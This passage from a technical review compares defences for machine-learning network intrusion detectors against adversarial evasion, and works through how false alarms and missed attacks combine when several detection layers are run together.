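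### The three families compared

The table below compares the three families of defence. "Measured" means that an experiment on network traffic supports the entry, and "argued" means that the entry follows from the design or researchers' reasoning. The measurements come from different experiments, so the numbers in a row indicate what kind of drawback to expect but can't be used to rank the families.

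| | Adversarial training | Anomaly detectors and tamper checks | Input transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point of action | Before the detector goes into service (argued) | Beside the classifier or in its place (argued) | Between scaling and the classifier (argued) |
| Attack examples | Needs labelled attacks and altered copies (argued) | Anomaly detectors need none, but many tamper checks need altered flows (argued) | Needs no altered flows, but a purifier has to see ordinary attacks (argued) |
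| Retraining | Needs fresh examples, at up to 0.95 seconds per realistic botnet flow (measured) | Needs a new threshold when traffic changes (measured) | Classifier can stay as it is, but a purifier needs retraining when traffic changes (argued) |
| Delay | None added to a prediction (measured) | 0.16 to 0.20 milliseconds per flow for all of AMDS (measured) | Small for rounding, about 280 times the computation for diffusion purification (argued) |
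| False alarms | From 0.7% to 1.1% in a voting ensemble (measured) | 5% for MANDA and 9% for Pawlicki's check (measured) | Six points of clean accuracy lost to purification, in unknown proportions of misses and false alarms (measured) |
| Main failure | Alterations unlike those in training (measured) | Attacks that look like normal traffic (measured) | Erasing the evidence of an attack, or an attacker who plans for the transformation (argued) |

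The first row follows a common division. Vitorino and colleagues call defences proactive if they act during training and reactive if they act when the model is in use.

These defences do not always add much delay or reduce accuracy. elShehaby and Matrawy argue that checks and randomisation before the model add delay, and that adversarial training often reduces accuracy. But AMDS takes a fifth of a millisecond, which hardly matters on a network with 12 flows a second. Adversarial training lowered the accuracy of Zhang and colleagues' ensemble from 98.7% to 98.3% on one dataset and raised it from 99.2% to 99.7% on the other.

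False alarms are a more consistent problem. Saini, Chennamaneni and Sawyerr (2024), in *A Review of the Duality of Adversarial Learning in Network Intrusion*, warn that anomaly-based detection can cause alert fatigue, in which analysts stop trusting alerts because so many are false. Running several defences together can worsen this problem.

### A layered arrangement

The protection from several defences doesn't simply add up when an operator runs them together, even though each family fails in a different way and one may catch what another misses. For example, one step of adversarial training raised the slowdown needed to evade the linear detector from 15% to 39%, while the toy autoencoder, with its threshold at 0.11, passes the flow once it lasts 45% longer. An attacker facing both the retrained detector and the autoencoder needs a 45% slowdown, the same as against the autoencoder alone,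 so adversarial training adds nothing to the pair against this attack.

To see how false alarms and misses combine, suppose the network with a million flows a day has three layers and the attacker has altered all 100 malicious flows.

| Layer | False-alarm rate | Altered attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained classifier | 1% | 25% |
| Anomaly detector | 1% | 40% |
| Tamper check | 5% | 30% |

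If the layers make mistakes independently and the system raises an alert whenever any layer flags the input, 25% × 40% × 30% = 3% of attacks get through. The false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.95, or about 6.9%.

Now suppose that 20 of the attacks run at half speed and look normal, so all three layers miss them. Each layer can have the same miss rate as before, but the combined system now misses at least 20 attacks instead of 3.

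The operator could also require two layers to agree before raising an alert. The next table compares the rules, assuming that false alarms are independent and that misses are also independent, except for the 20 half-speed flows.

| Rule | False alerts a day | Missed, independent failures | Missed, 20 shared failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 10,000 | 25 | 25 |
| Any layer objects | 69,000 | 3 | 20 |
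| Two layers agree | 1,100 | 24 | 24 |

If the layers fail independently, alerting when any one of them flags traffic catches 21 more attacks than alerting only when they agree. If they share failures, it catches only four more and raises about 68,000 extra false alerts. The overlap between the layers' failures therefore matters as much as how good each layer is.

### Evidence that failures coincide

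The three networks that Zhang and colleagues trained show how much the attacks missed by different detectors can overlap. Each network missed just under 5% of unaltered attacks. If the misses had been independent, a system that alerts when any of the three does would have missed about one attack in 10,000. It actually missed 4.6%, the same share as the best network alone. The networks have different designs, but they were trained on the same flows and features, and all were weak on infiltration because the timing feature was missing.

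The networks' false alarms overlapped too. Three networks with false-alarm rates near 0.6% would together flag about 1.8% of benign flows if their errors were independent, but the ensemble flagged only 0.7%. Overlap therefore reduces both the false alarms that extra layers add and the benefit they bring. It also makes the last table's figure of 1,100 false alerts optimistic, because an unusual but harmless flow may trigger two layers at once.

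Defence layers that use different data are less likely to fail on the same attack. A second model trained on the same flow features adds less than a record of what programs do on the targeted computer, because slowing down a port scan changes the timing features that both models rely on.

The order of the layers also matters. If a purifier comes first, the anomaly detector receives a flow that already looks more normal, and it may miss the attack. It would be better to send the original flow to the anomaly detector and the tamper check, and the cleaned flow only to the classifier. AMDS shows a similar danger in letting an early layer clear traffic, because an attack that evades that layer is never checked by the others.

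Before deploying another layer, an operator can measure how much the layers overlap by sending the same altered attacks through all of them and counting those that get past every one. Some of these attacks have to be designed to evade all the layers together. Doing the same with benign traffic shows how many new false alerts the extra layer would add.
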